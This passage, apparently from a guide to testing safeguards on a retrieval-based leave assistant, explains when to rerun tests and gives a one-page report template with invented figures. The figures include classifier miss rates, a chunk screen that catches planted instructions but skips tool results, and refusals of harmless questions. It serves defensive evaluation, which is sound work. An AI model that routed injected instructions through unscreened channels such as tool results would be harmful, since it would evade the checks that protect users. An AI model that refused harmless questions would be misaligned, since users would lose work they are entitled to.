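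The marker test needs few enough resources to run automatically with each release of the system. The paired test needs more, so a smaller sample might do for minor changes, as long as the operator reports the wider interval. A hosted model or guardrail may also change without any action by the operator, which is a reason to repeat both tests on a schedule.

### A compact report

A reader needs the versions, the sample sizes and both kinds of error to judge a result. The invented entries below fit on one page:

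| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System and date | Closed copy of the leave assistant, 1 October 2026 |
| Versions | Model, retriever, template and every guardrail, with thresholds |
| Marker test | Chunk screen read 6 of 7 routes; it did not read tool results |
| Input classifier, 1,000 harmful questions | Missed 20.0% without documents and 24.7% with them; rise of 4.7 points (2.7 to 6.7) |
| Flips | 78 negative, 31 positive |
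| Chunk screen, planted instructions | Missed 0 of 300 (true rate could be about 1%) |
| Chunk screen, benign chunks | Flagged 36 of 3,000, or 1.2% (0.9% to 1.7%) |
| Whole system, harmless questions | Refused 14 of 1,000; sent 11 to a person |
| Judges | Two automated judges; people checked 200 random answers |
| Adaptive attackers | Not tested |
| Other limits | English only; one run per question; no images |

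The marker result comes before the detection rates because it determines which content they apply to. In this example, the chunk screen's perfect score does not apply to instructions in tool results.
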